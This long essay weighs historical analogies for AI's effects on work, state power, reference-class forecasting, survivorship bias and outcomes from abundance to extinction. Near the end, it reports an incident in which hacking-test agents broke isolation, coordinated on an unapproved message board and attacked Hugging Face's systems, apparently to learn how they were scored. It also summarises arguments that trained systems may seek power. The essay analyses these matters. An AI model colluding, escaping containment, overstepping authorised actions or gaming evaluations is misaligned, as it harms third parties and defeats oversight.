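Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because it replaces workers and can copy itself, which could drive its spread. If AI could largely install itself, a shortage of trained people would hold a country back much less. The country that invented it might then gain more than Ding's history implies, but so might any other country that obtained a copy.

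In testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee, Ding (2023) limited the argument to economic competition, saying that it had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. The Opium War shows why this limit is important. Britain could send steamers up Chinese rivers without first mechanising most of its economy, although Garfinkel expects military change from general-purpose technologies to be gradual too. A country whose AI was far better at hacking or weapons design could likewise gain an advantage long before its hospitals and offices had reorganised. The historical evidence supports the fear of a brief military advantage more than it supports the idea that the first inventor will dominate the world economy.

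### The argument that states need their people

AI could also change how governments treat their own citizens. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument about the incentives of governments and companies. Put together, it runs as follows:

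1. Modern states depend on their people to do the work, pay the taxes and serve as soldiers, police and officials.
2. This dependence helped people to win votes, schooling and welfare.
3. AI could do the work and staff the army and the offices, while taxes on AI profits replaced taxes on wages.
4. Rulers would then have less reason to look after people, and people would have less power to make them.
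5. Laws, elections and property would not protect people for long once the dependence had gone.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions serving their interests. One is deliberate action, such as voting or boycotting a company. The other comes from the institutions' need for people to do their work. For example, a government that orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, because the crowd may include their families. An army of machines could remove this safeguard without any change to the constitution.

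Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies and states to replace people with AI. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a state that keeps a human army may fear a neighbour with an automated one. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can also spend some of that money on influencing politics and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to stop them. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but no longer decide anything important. In the extreme one, they can't afford land and energy because AI systems put these to more profitable use, and humanity might die out.

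Drago and Laine say that powerful organisations look after people because people make money for them and can threaten their hold on power. In their example, parents may always prefer human teachers, but a government that gains nothing from an educated workforce has little financial reason to pay for them.

### Whether being needed won people their rights

Kulveit and colleagues rely on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they needed their subjects' money and service. They also cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and became democracies about two generations later. Another example is Britain, which gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30 in 1918, after more than two years of conscription.

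But other British evidence shows that employers and the state sometimes coerced workers when employers needed them. Until 1875, a worker who broke an employment contract could be criminally prosecuted. Vickers and Ziebarth (2019), in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change*, report that prosecutions increased when the textile, iron and coal industries were booming and employers needed workers most. After Parliament changed the law, wages rose in the counties where prosecutions had been common. American cotton planters needed enslaved workers even more and gave them no rights. Swiss women worked and paid taxes for generations but could not vote in national elections until 1971.

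In the Swing riots of 1830, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines that were taking their winter work. The machines had made them less valuable to their employers, but their protest still had political effects. According to research that Vickers and Ziebarth cite, voters who had experienced the riots later favoured more reform-minded politicians. In 1832, Parliament passed the Great Reform Act, which gave seats to the growing industrial cities and lowered the property requirement for voting. Rivalry within the elite and bargaining between king and Parliament also influenced the act, and most labourers still had no vote. In 1834, Parliament made poor relief harsher by requiring people who wanted help to enter workhouses.

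These cases suggest that being needed helped people mainly when they could also strike, riot, leave or vote, so the claim that states' need for workers produced democracy is too simple. The conclusion about AI is still almost as worrying, because AI could also make protest less effective. A government with automated surveillance and policing might be able to stop a riot before it began. Automating the police and the army may therefore be more dangerous for citizens' rights than automating offices.

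### Lessons from oil states

States that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test, because they need less money from their citizens. Countries rich in natural resources often have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse." Drago and Laine named the "intelligence curse" after it, and argue that AI would provide a similar income that never runs out.

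Oil states differ enormously, however. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and each kept the same autocrat for decades. Child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they fear a revolt. This fits the lesson of the Swing riots, and Drago and Laine warn that AI could remove that fear.

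In a study that Drago and Laine cite, most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had stable elections, working courts and an honest civil service before it found oil. Its national fund now holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person.

Norway is only a mild test of the argument, because about 70% of the state's revenue still comes from other sources, most adults work, and the army and police are made up of Norwegians. If the fund paid out 3% a year, each person would receive about $9,000, which is useful but too little to live on in Norway. No oil state has yet shown how a democracy acts when it needs almost none of its citizens to pay taxes, work, or serve in the army and police.

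### Law, ownership and votes

The claim that legal and political rights would not last is the least certain part of the argument. Retired people already depend on such rights rather than on work. Their pensions and healthcare are expensive for the state, yet governments rarely dare to cut these benefits because so many retired people vote. Working people also have a reason to protect pensions, since they expect to need them. If nobody worked, everyone would have a similar interest in keeping public benefits, and voters would have a strong reason to tax AI companies.

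Owning shares in AI companies, directly or through a public fund, could also help people. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people well off, but doubt it would keep them in control. Owners might be unable to check what their AI managers were doing, and politicians might depend on AI for advice on interpreting and changing the law. This loss of control seems harder to solve than poverty, because giving people money would not fix it.

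Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include every process that makes the danger worse and none that would slow it, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Historically, people have organised against changes they feared, and Jedlička expects the same with AI, perhaps before the most powerful systems exist. The expectation of mass unemployment could cause political upheaval on its own, just as a rumour can bankrupt a sound bank if enough customers believe it.

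This is a good criticism of treating disempowerment as the natural course of events. It is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and resist, and answer that growing corporate influence could defeat them. Jedlička also gives little reason to think conflict would end well. The timing of resistance probably matters more than whether it happens. Strikes are most effective while employers still need workers, and soldiers can refuse orders only while armies still employ them. Norway's experience also suggests that people should secure their claims to new wealth before it arrives.

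### Machines first, laws later

British workers gained most of their protections long after the machines appeared. Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. The last column of the table shows when each law would have come if events had moved ten times as fast, as Hassabis expects with AI:

| Year | Change in the law | Years after Arkwright's mill | At ten times the speed |
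|---|---|---|---|
| 1833 | The Factory Act limits children's hours in textile mills and creates inspectors | 62 | 6 years |
| 1867 | Many working men in towns gain the vote | 96 | 10 years |
| 1871 | Trade unions gain legal recognition | 100 | 10 years |
| 1875 | Breaking an employment contract stops being a crime | 104 | 10 years |
| 1880 | School becomes compulsory for young children | 109 | 11 years |

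The Factory Act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited those aged nine to twelve to nine hours a day. Parliament had passed limits in 1802 and 1819, but many mill owners ignored them because there was no effective inspection. The 1833 act still provided only four inspectors for the whole country.

Parliament could act much faster when property owners wanted something. Vickers and Ziebarth describe the many acts it passed to reorganise land rights, including enclosures, which turned common pasture into private farms. By one estimate they cite, enclosure raised national income by about 1.5% in 1770, but people who had grazed animals on the commons lost out. Much of the delay in protecting workers was therefore political, because most of them could not vote. Workers in today's democracies can vote, which is a reason to expect a quicker response to AI.

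AI law in force in October 2026 is still limited. The European Union bans some uses of AI and sets duties for companies that make general-purpose AI models. But it has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Mondaq reports that New York's RAISE Act, which covers the most advanced models, takes effect in January 2027. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary, and the British government's *Artificial intelligence update* of the same month lists no bill on the most advanced models. These measures mostly concern the safety and use of AI systems, and they do much less than the Factory Act and its successors did to establish what workers are owed.

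A ten-year transition would leave time for two or three British general elections, but perhaps only one major law like the EU's AI Act. The European Commission proposed that act in April 2021, and its postponed duties will begin between six and a half and seven and a half years later. A government that waited for clear evidence of mass displacement of workers before drafting such a law might not finish until after the transition was over.

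Governments can move faster in an emergency. In 2020 Britain took only weeks to set up a scheme that, at its peak, paid part of the wages of almost nine million people. Older programmes can also help. Vickers and Ziebarth note that American disability insurance became one of the main responses to the decline of factory work, although Congress had created it for other reasons. Money can therefore reach people quickly if a government wants to send it and can tax whoever is earning it. But British workers during the Industrial Revolution also needed an inspectorate and trade unions, which take longer to build.

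## What a single historical case can and cannot show

Anyone who bases a timetable for AI laws on Britain's factory acts assumes that industrialisation is the right case to learn from. A historian of nuclear weapons might look at arms treaties instead and arrive at a different timetable. Forecasters call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of past cases used to predict how a new case will go, and a forecast can change completely depending on which set the forecaster chooses.

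Insurers face the same problem when a 20-year-old nurse wants to insure a sports car, because young drivers, nurses and sports-car owners have different accident rates. An insurer with enough customers can look up the accident rate for 20-year-old nurses with sports cars, but nobody can do the equivalent for advanced AI because there are no earlier cases.

### Four reference classes

| Past cases | What AI may share with them | What they lead one to expect | An important difference |
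|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and electricity | Most industries can use it, but only after reorganising | Gradual gains over decades, with people still doing most of the work | AI might replace people in most kinds of work |
| The farming and industrial revolutions | It could remove the main limit on output | A lasting rise in the growth rate | AI has not yet removed that limit |
| Nuclear weapons | A few people could do sudden, irreversible harm | Ordinary life continues under a lasting risk of disaster | Bombs need rare materials, while AI models are cheap to copy |
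| A more capable species | Greater ability, used for goals of its own | The less capable group loses control of its future | People build AI and train it to be useful to them |

These expectations only partly conflict, because they concern different outcomes. As with Reid's planets and Schaumann's painkiller, a likeness is useful only if it is connected to the feature one wants to predict. Electricity spread slowly because owners had to rebuild their factories. Hospitals must also reorganise to use AI, so electricity is a good guide to how fast they will change, but a poor one to whether a terrorist could use AI to design a virus, which doesn't require reorganising an institution. Nuclear weapons are closer to that case, since the same knowledge serves peaceful and violent ends and the harm can be permanent.

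*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) recommends using several comparisons at once. It compares AI's risks to those of nuclear technology, its effects on work to those of the Industrial Revolution, and its markets to those of fifty years of computing. Personal computers, the internet and mobile phones each reached ordinary users quickly, while a few large companies kept control of production, and Makrehchi expects the same of AI. He concludes that governments can manage AI's typical effects but should prepare separately for rare disasters. This advice is sensible for planning, but it leaves open how likely the disasters are.

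Makrehchi also argues that history contains no true singularity, a break so complete that existing laws and institutions stop working. His examples include the printing press, the Black Death and the Columbian Exchange (the movement of people, crops and diseases between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492). He writes that states and markets absorbed the exchange, but whether they did depends on the society. European states absorbed it, while European diseases killed most Native Americans, and the Aztec and Inca states did not survive the conquest.

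People who compare AI to a more capable species usually cite the Neanderthals, who died out about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into Europe. The essay *"We've been fine before, so we'll be fine again" is a fallacy* attributes their extinction to competition from *Homo sapiens*, although researchers still debate how much climate and small populations contributed. Nobody designed *Homo sapiens* to help Neanderthals, whereas companies choose what they train AI to do. The comparison therefore applies only to AI that is more capable than people and has goals that conflict with human goals. If such a system existed, the Neanderthals' extinction would be a much better guide to its effects than the history of steam power.

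Some sceptics use a very different reference class for warnings about AI, which is past predictions that the world was about to end. All of those predictions have failed. According to *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, Ryan Briggs argues that warnings about AI belong in this class, and he notes in a reply that they closely match religious prophecies. The stories are alike, but people may use a familiar story to describe something strange, and the record of past prophets has no causal connection with what a computer program can do. The failures are a good reason to ask for a specific mechanism before believing such a warning, but they do little to justify ignoring a mechanism once someone has supplied one.

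### Language, chemistry and the assembly line

Other writers think steam is the wrong comparison even for AI's ordinary uses. Fang and colleagues prefer to compare AI with language, particularly writing. Clay tablets let people store more than they could remember, and printing made copies cheap. They think AI continues this history by taking over some of the reasoning as well. They note that Socrates, in Plato's dialogues, warned that writing would ruin people's memories, yet literacy greatly extended what people could think about.

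The comparison works well for AI that helps people think, but its optimistic conclusion depends on people remaining necessary. In the paper's main formula, AI multiplies human mental capacity and effort, so output would be zero without people. A clay tablet needed a reader, but an AI system that reads a contract, drafts a reply and sends it may not need a person. Another formula in the paper allows for this by having AI perform whole tasks alone.

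Chemistry is another candidate. Like AI, it is a method that yields many unrelated products, including weapons. Fritz Haber's process for making ammonia from the nitrogen in air led to cheap fertiliser and to explosives, and Haber himself directed Germany's use of poison gas in the First World War. Governments responded with separate rules for medicines, pesticides and chemical weapons rather than one law on chemistry. This suggests that people could regulate each use of AI separately. This approach works less well for a general system that one person can use for medicine and another for weapons.

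People who compare AI with industrialisation can still disagree about which part of it AI resembles. *Industrialization/Computerization Analogies* compares the computer with the steam engine and AI with the assembly line, which reorganised work that engines had already mechanised. It predicts that AI will quickly make people richer and move them into new jobs rather than leave them unemployed. A commenter objects that once AI matches human ability, people will do almost nothing better than AI. The reply is that such AI will eventually arrive, but that the economy may need 15 to 30 years of growth before anyone can afford it. The disagreement is then about how much AI will cost, which can't be determined from the history of the assembly line.

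### Why two cases are weak evidence

There are very few historical cases to compare with AI, however one matches the parts. Wrigley, in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, counts only one earlier transformation of comparable size, the adoption of farming.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, uses a coin of unknown bias to show how evidence grows with the number of cases. Suppose 40% of the flips land heads. After 20 flips, that result is only one and a half times as likely with a coin that has a 40% chance of heads as with a fair coin. After 400 flips, it is about three thousand times as likely.

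Now treat each great transition as a flip that humanity either survives or does not:

| Chance of surviving each transition | Chance of surviving two | Chance of surviving twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 82% |
| 90% | 81% | 12% |
| 50% | 25% | About 1 in a million |

Surviving twenty transitions would all but rule out a 50% risk of extinction in each. Surviving only two favours a 1% risk over a 50% risk by about four to one, and hardly distinguishes 1% from 10%. The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same every time, and people dispute whether that holds for AI.

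Even the outcome of the industrial transition is not settled. Wrigley compares it with Pandora's jar, which in Greek myth released evils into the world along with hope. Fossil fuels made people rich but are changing the climate, and the power to destroy has grown along with the power to produce. He thinks most people would call the Industrial Revolution a success, but considers the final verdict uncertain.

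A single case is more useful for learning how something happens than for estimating how often. British history contains many smaller comparisons, such as between the spinners who found other work and the weavers who did not, and these are good evidence about how machines affect pay. But in all of them, people still did the work machines could not do, so studying more trades or counties would not show what happens when machines can do nearly everything. A single case can also disprove a claim that something is impossible, as industrialisation disproved the idea that growth could never speed up.

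### The survivors' record

Odds of four to one may still give too much weight to past survival, because historians exist only in worlds that survived. If the inhabitants of a thousand planets went through two transitions, each with a 50% chance of extinction, about 250 planets would still have historians, and all of them would find no extinction in their planet's record.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people systematically underestimate the probability of disasters that would leave nobody to record them. *We live in the luckiest timeline* makes the stronger claim that humanity's survival provides "basically zero insight" into that probability.

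Thomas disagrees. He takes an example from Ćirković and colleagues in which a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and only one eruption in ten is survivable:

1. Out of 100 periods, 50 have no eruption, 5 have an eruption that life survives, and 45 have a fatal one.
2. Survivors have lived only through periods of the 55 harmless or survivable kinds, so they find eruptions in 5 out of 55, or 9%. The true rate is 5.5 times as high.
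3. However, the chance of surviving ten such periods is only about 1 in 400. If eruptions really came in 9% of periods, the chance would be about 43%.
4. A long history is therefore strong evidence that eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that this cancels the underestimate, so survivors with a long record should believe roughly the rate they observe.

The underlying disagreement is about what counts as evidence. If a researcher seeks out 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are no evidence that the diet is healthy, because the researcher chose them for their age. If the researcher had instead picked people on the diet at random when they were young, and all of them had reached 100, that would be excellent evidence. Thomas argues that survival is not uninformative merely because people could not have observed their own extinction. His argument is convincing, but it requires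 a long record.

Such a record exists for natural disasters. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the 200,000 years or more that *Homo sapiens* has existed. If nature had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. They also tested whether survivors' luck could explain the record. Accounting for this changed their estimate little unless the ability to do science required a long and nearly fixed time to develop, which they find implausible. Without such a requirement, a species that survived to develop science in a very dangerous world would usually have done so early, and its history would be short.

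They add that no similar guarantee covers dangers our ancestors never faced. For such dangers, the transitions to farming and industry are a tiny sample compared with 200,000 years of human survival. Whoever is right about the selection effect, humanity's survival of those two transitions is weak evidence about AI.

Disasters that fall short of extinction are better evidence because they leave survivors who can record them. *"We've been fine before, so we'll be fine again" is a fallacy* describes a simulation of 100,000 worlds that suffer disasters killing 2% to 100% of their people. The survivors' records were fairly accurate except about extinction. When the worst disasters also did lasting damage to population growth, survivors underestimated the most severe non-extinction disasters by about half. The worlds are simulated, so the exact size of the error means little, but a record that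 is wrong by a factor of two is still useful. A commenter on *We live in the luckiest timeline* similarly objects that people who draw conclusions from the absence of nuclear war should also learn from the world wars.

On that evidence, the industrial age has killed many people but has not come close to wiping out humanity. Muehlhauser estimates that the First World War and the 1918 influenza together killed about 4% of the world's population. This record is somewhat reassuring about dangers that range from small to large, such as wars and epidemics, because people can use the small ones to estimate how often large ones will happen. It is less reassuring about an AI system that people could not stop, because there might be few smaller disasters to learn from first.

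### What steam engines could not do

AI could also be dangerous in ways that have no industrial precedent. Watt's engines had a governor, a pair of spinning balls that opened or closed the steam valve to keep the speed steady. If someone jammed the valve, the governor had no other way to control the speed. If one way of reaching its goal is blocked, an AI agent can try others, including some its developers never considered.

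AI models are also easier to copy than steam engines were. Every new engine needed iron, skilled fitters and a building, so engines multiplied slowly. A trained AI model is a file, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run thousands of copies. A burst boiler killed the people nearby, but a flaw in an AI model is present in every copy. Makrehchi thinks treaties like those that limited nuclear weapons may be too slow for something that spreads this easily.

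Steam engines helped people make more steam engines by draining coal mines and powering the tools that cut metal parts. But engineers had to think of every improvement. AI already writes some of the code used to develop its successors, although Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

Finally, AI agents can do things that nobody authorised. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August, reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They appeared to be trying mainly to find out how the test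 was scored.

The incident is weak evidence that AI systems seek power, since the agents were in a hacking test and their apparent aim was narrow. It is much better evidence that they can work together to pursue an assigned goal by means their owner did not intend, which steam engines could not do.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that AI is still a tool. OpenAI built these agents, gave them computers and a task, and moved to contain them once it discovered what had happened. A company can be liable for such damage, and a government can forbid tests without proper barriers. Makrehchi similarly argues that the outcome of industrialisation depended less on the machines than on institutions, and that factories caused political conflict because a few people owned them. Boilers are an example of what institutions can do. After many fatal explosions, British engine users organised regular inspections,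 and Parliament passed a law in 1882 requiring official inquiries.

This reply is strong for today's systems, because owners decide where AI runs and what it can access, and the law can influence those decisions. But calling AI a tool does not show that its owner can control it. A guard dog is property, and it can still bite the wrong person. Liability also applies mostly after harm has occurred, so it gives little protection against irreparable harm. The comparison with steam is therefore reasonable for AI that acts only within limits its owner can enforce, and it becomes misleading as those limits weaken.

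### The economists who expected growth to end

Most people living through the Industrial Revolution did not recognise it as one. Wrigley says that an ordinary person in the 1790s would have known there was a revolution in France but been astonished to hear of one at home. Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, the leading economists of the age, all rejected the possibility of lasting growth that would keep raising most people's living standards.

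Their argument was sound for the economies they knew. The supply of land was fixed and limited industry as well as food, so better methods could only delay the end of growth. Making more woollen cloth required more pasture for sheep, and making more iron required more woodland for charcoal, so growing industries competed with farmers and each other for land.

The argument failed because coal provided energy without needing fields. The economists could have noticed this. Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year Boulton and Watt's first engines began operating. By Wrigley's figures, coal supplied nearly four-fifths of all energy in England and Wales in 1800, before Ricardo published his *Principles*.

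*The Classical Theory of Economic Growth* points out that the classical economists could hardly help being impressed by the changes of their time, and in *The classical economists* (2016), Wrigley agrees that they knew England had advanced a great deal over the previous two centuries. Historians disagree about how soon these economists expected growth to stop, but they were wrong to think that it had to. According to Times Higher Education's *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise*, Wrigley argues that they described exactly what had happened in earlier periods of industrial advance. For him, the main puzzle about the Industrial Revolution is why growth did not end, rather than how it began.

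Economists who expect bottlenecks to limit AI's effect on growth reason much as Ricardo did. They identify an input that nobody can expand quickly and conclude that it will hold back everything else. They may be right, as Ricardo was about earlier economies, but his example is a reason not to be certain, because although the limit he relied on was real, people were already finding a way around it. The same caution applies to anyone certain that AI will destroy humanity, since that forecast also rests on a model of something nobody has observed.

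The story does not support optimists either. Malthus wrote his essay on population partly to rebut William Godwin, who in 1793 had predicted a future without war, crime or government and had speculated that people might stop dying. Industrialisation brought none of these. The modern argument that new technology always creates enough new jobs also extends a past pattern into a new situation, as the classical economists' forecast did. It draws on about two centuries of experience, many fewer than Malthus had.

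But people remember the classical economists' forecast because it failed, and they pay less attention to the earlier booms that faded as such a theory would predict, so this case does not show that doubters are usually wrong. Public attention is also a poor measure of a technology's importance in either direction. People in the 1790s overlooked a real revolution, and today's excitement about AI is not evidence of another.

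### Neustadt and May's two columns

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the American presidency, and the historian Ernest May set out a way to use history with less risk of being misled. They advise decision-makers to separate what they know from what is unclear and what they presume, and only then to list the likenesses and differences between the past case and the present one. The Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto* gives May's rule of thumb that anyone who can't list at least three of each should consult a historian.

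The New York Review of Books describes two of their examples. In 1950 President Truman compared North Korea's invasion of the South with the aggression of the 1930s. The comparison supported driving the invaders back, but Truman went on to invade the North, and China entered the war. In 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, did list similarities and differences between the American position in Vietnam and the French one in 1954, and found almost no similarities. But France was defeated in 1954. Comparing America with France in 1950, or guessing at America's position in 1968, would have been far less comforting. A list can therefore mislead if its writer picks a convenient date. Anyone comparing AI in 2026 with industrial Britain has to choose between 1780, when machines were rare, and 1840, when weavers were starving.

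We can apply the method to the claim that AI will eventually raise most people's wages because industrialisation did. British real wages did eventually rise a great deal, but it is unclear how much human work AI will be able to do, and at what cost. The claim assumes that employers will need more workers as output grows.

| Likenesses | Differences |
|---|---|
| Machines do work that employers used to pay people for | A power loom could not learn a mechanic's job, while a general AI system might learn new jobs as they appear |
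| Cheaper production in one task can raise demand for workers in the next, as spinning machines did for weavers | New mills needed more workers, while AI that runs other AI may need few |
| Owners must invest heavily before the gains spread | Most British workers could not vote in 1840, while workers in today's democracies can |

The entries are evenly split, so we need to ask which of them affect wages and how. Heavy investment helped to raise British wages because new mills needed workers, but it may not do so again if AI does most of the new work. Cheaper production helps workers only while the next task still needs people. The right to vote makes people more likely to share in AI's gains, but through taxes and benefits rather than wages. The inference therefore holds if, and only if, AI leaves plenty of work that people do better or more cheaply.

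Neustadt and May also ask what new evidence would change a presumption, a step that *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) calls "Alexander's Question". Here, that evidence would be a labour share that falls for years while output rises, or new kinds of job that employers give to AI from the start. The labour share has not fallen much so far, and nobody seems to regularly count the new jobs that go straight to AI.

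## The possible outcomes, from utopia to catastrophe

If labour's share of income fell for years, it would be clear that workers were losing ground, but not what kind of society would result. The possible futures range from prosperous, free societies to tyrannies and, at worst, human extinction. Comparing them requires definitions, because writers use "utopia" and "catastrophe" to mean very different things.

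### Seven outcomes

- Extinction: no humans survive.
- Permanent loss of human control: people survive, but AI systems make the important decisions and people can never take that power back.
- Lasting tyranny: one person or a small group rules everyone else, and nobody has a realistic way to remove them.
- A stable but mediocre world: life is tolerable, perhaps better than today, but society is stuck far below what it could have become.
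- Ordinary progress: AI raises incomes and improves health much as electricity and computers did, and people deal with problems as they arise.
- Great abundance: AI makes goods, energy and medicine so cheap that there is enough for everyone, whether or not everyone gets a share.
- Utopia: a world close to the best that anyone could feasibly create. People also use the word more loosely for any world whose inhabitants are happy, free and well off.

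An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. "Potential" here means how good a future people could still bring about, so permanent tyranny would normally be an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one. A plague that killed hundreds of millions would not be one if the survivors rebuilt.

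Lock-in is a state of the world, good or bad, that nobody inside it can change any more. An outside event, such as an asteroid impact, could still end a locked-in dictatorship even though its subjects could not.

### Three scales

| Outcome | How good is life? | For whom? | Can people change course? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | There is none | Nobody | No |
| Loss of control | Anything from misery to comfort | Depends on the AI systems' aims | No |
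| Lasting tyranny | Splendid for a few, often terrible for the rest | The rulers | No |
| Stable but mediocre | Tolerable | Most people | No |
| Ordinary progress | Slowly improving | Most people, unevenly | Yes |
| Great abundance | Materially excellent | Depends on who owns AI and whether they share | Depends on who governs |
| Utopia | Excellent | Everyone whose welfare matters | Yes, though its best features are hard to destroy |

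Ranking the outcomes on a single scale from bad to good would hide most of the differences between them. Suppose each year of life is scored out of 100. In a democracy, AI ruins many workers and the score drops to 40 for thirty years, but people vote and organise until they raise it to 90. A dictatorship holds the score at 60 forever. After thirty years the dictatorship leads by 1,800 points to 1,200. The totals are equal after fifty years, and after three hundred the democracy leads by 25,500 to 18,000. The two could still be ranked by their totals, but only after deciding how long each would last and whose lives to count.

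The same technology can also lead to several outcomes at once. Convergence Analysis lists mass unemployment and an end to scarcity as separate possible effects of AI, but a country could have both if machines produced plenty and their owners kept it.

### How AI could bring abundance

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives one of the most detailed accounts of a good future in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and can complete weeks-long projects without help.

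Amodei then argues that extra intelligence may achieve little when something else is in short supply, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories but lack the data to choose between them. There are other limits too: cells grow only so fast, chaotic systems remain unpredictable, and laws and habits change slowly. He expects such limits to hold AI back considerably at first, but less as it finds ways around them.

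Amodei's most confident predictions concern biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. Such discoveries often come late. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. To Amodei, this suggests that biologists lacked insight more than equipment. If AI made these discoveries ten times as often, biology and medicine would make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments must wait for the results of others.

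Some of Amodei's forecasts go beyond the trends he cites. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, which would cut them by 87% in a century. The 95% reduction he thinks possible would take almost 150 years at that rate. He also suggests that lifespans could double to 150 years, because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. But much of that earlier gain came from preventing deaths in childhood, which are now rare in rich countries. Reaching 150 would require slowing ageing, and he accepts that the biology is different from that behind the earlier gain.

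He is less sure that AI can end poverty, since corruption and weak governments are not mainly problems of intelligence. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in poor countries, half from better economic decisions and half from new technology. At that rate, if the population stayed the same, income per head in sub-Saharan Africa would rise from about $2,000 to $12,400 in ten years, close to China's today. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy or peace, because both sides in a conflict can use it and it would improve propaganda and surveillance.

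Demis Hassabis hopes for even more. *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he expects "radical abundance" and a golden era of discovery within 10 to 15 years, with better energy sources and eventually travel to the stars. In the Stanford talk that McDowell published, he said that humanity would for the first time live in a "non-zero sum world", in which one person's gain need not be another's loss. Industrialisation had already largely achieved this, since incomes and population grew together. Even with the resources of the solar system, some things would stay scarce, such as political power and houses by a particular beach.

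The best evidence for Hassabis's optimism is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the structures of proteins. In fifty years, biologists had determined about 150,000 structures by experiment. AlphaFold predicted some 200 million, and DeepMind released them for free. However, knowing a protein's structure is only an early step towards a drug. Lichtenberg reports that the cancer drugs of Isomorphic Labs, the company Hassabis leads to develop medicines with AI, were still in preclinical trials in February 2026. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that the industry should stop talking about curing cancer and do it.

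He hopes that profits from treatments for rich countries will pay for cures for diseases of the poor. That could save many lives, but patients would depend on the company's generosity. He also acknowledges that nobody has worked out how everyone would share in a world of abundance.

### Life without necessary work

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) assumes that all of this succeeds and asks what people would do with their lives. If machines did all paid work, people could still exercise, study, garden and raise children. But sufficiently advanced technology would remove the practical need for most of these activities. A pill could make people as fit as running does, and a robot might look after a child better than a tired parent.

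Bostrom thinks much would still be worth having, including pleasure, rich experiences, activities people enjoy for their own sake, and goals they set themselves. A golfer, for example, could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but that wouldn't be playing golf. Relationships and traditions can also create tasks that no machine could take over. A woman who asks her father to speak at her wedding wants the speech to come from him, even if someone else could give a better one.

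Amodei similarly says that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. He finds it harder to say how people would support themselves once AI is cheap and better at everything. His answer about meaning works well for hobbies, but less well for a nurse or a scientist who values being needed, since nobody's life depends on how well someone plays a game. Losing the sense of being needed would make utopia less good, but it wouldn't be a catastrophe, because the loss would be small compared with the end of most disease and poverty.

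### How AI could cause catastrophe

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei turns to the dangers and asks what a national security adviser should fear if the "country of geniuses" suddenly appeared.

One fear is that AI systems will pursue aims their makers did not intend. Developers train a system on a vast number of examples and tasks instead of writing its behaviour line by line, so they can't be sure what it has learned. According to a long-standing argument, power helps with almost any goal, so a system trained to achieve many goals will learn to seek power, eventually at humanity's expense. Amodei thinks this argument is too neat to show that disaster is inevitable, or even probable. Anthropic's researchers find that models take on humanlike personalities from their training text rather than single-mindedly pursuing one goal. Amodei still considers it plausible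 that a very capable system could acquire destructive aims in some stranger way, perhaps from stories about AI rebellions.

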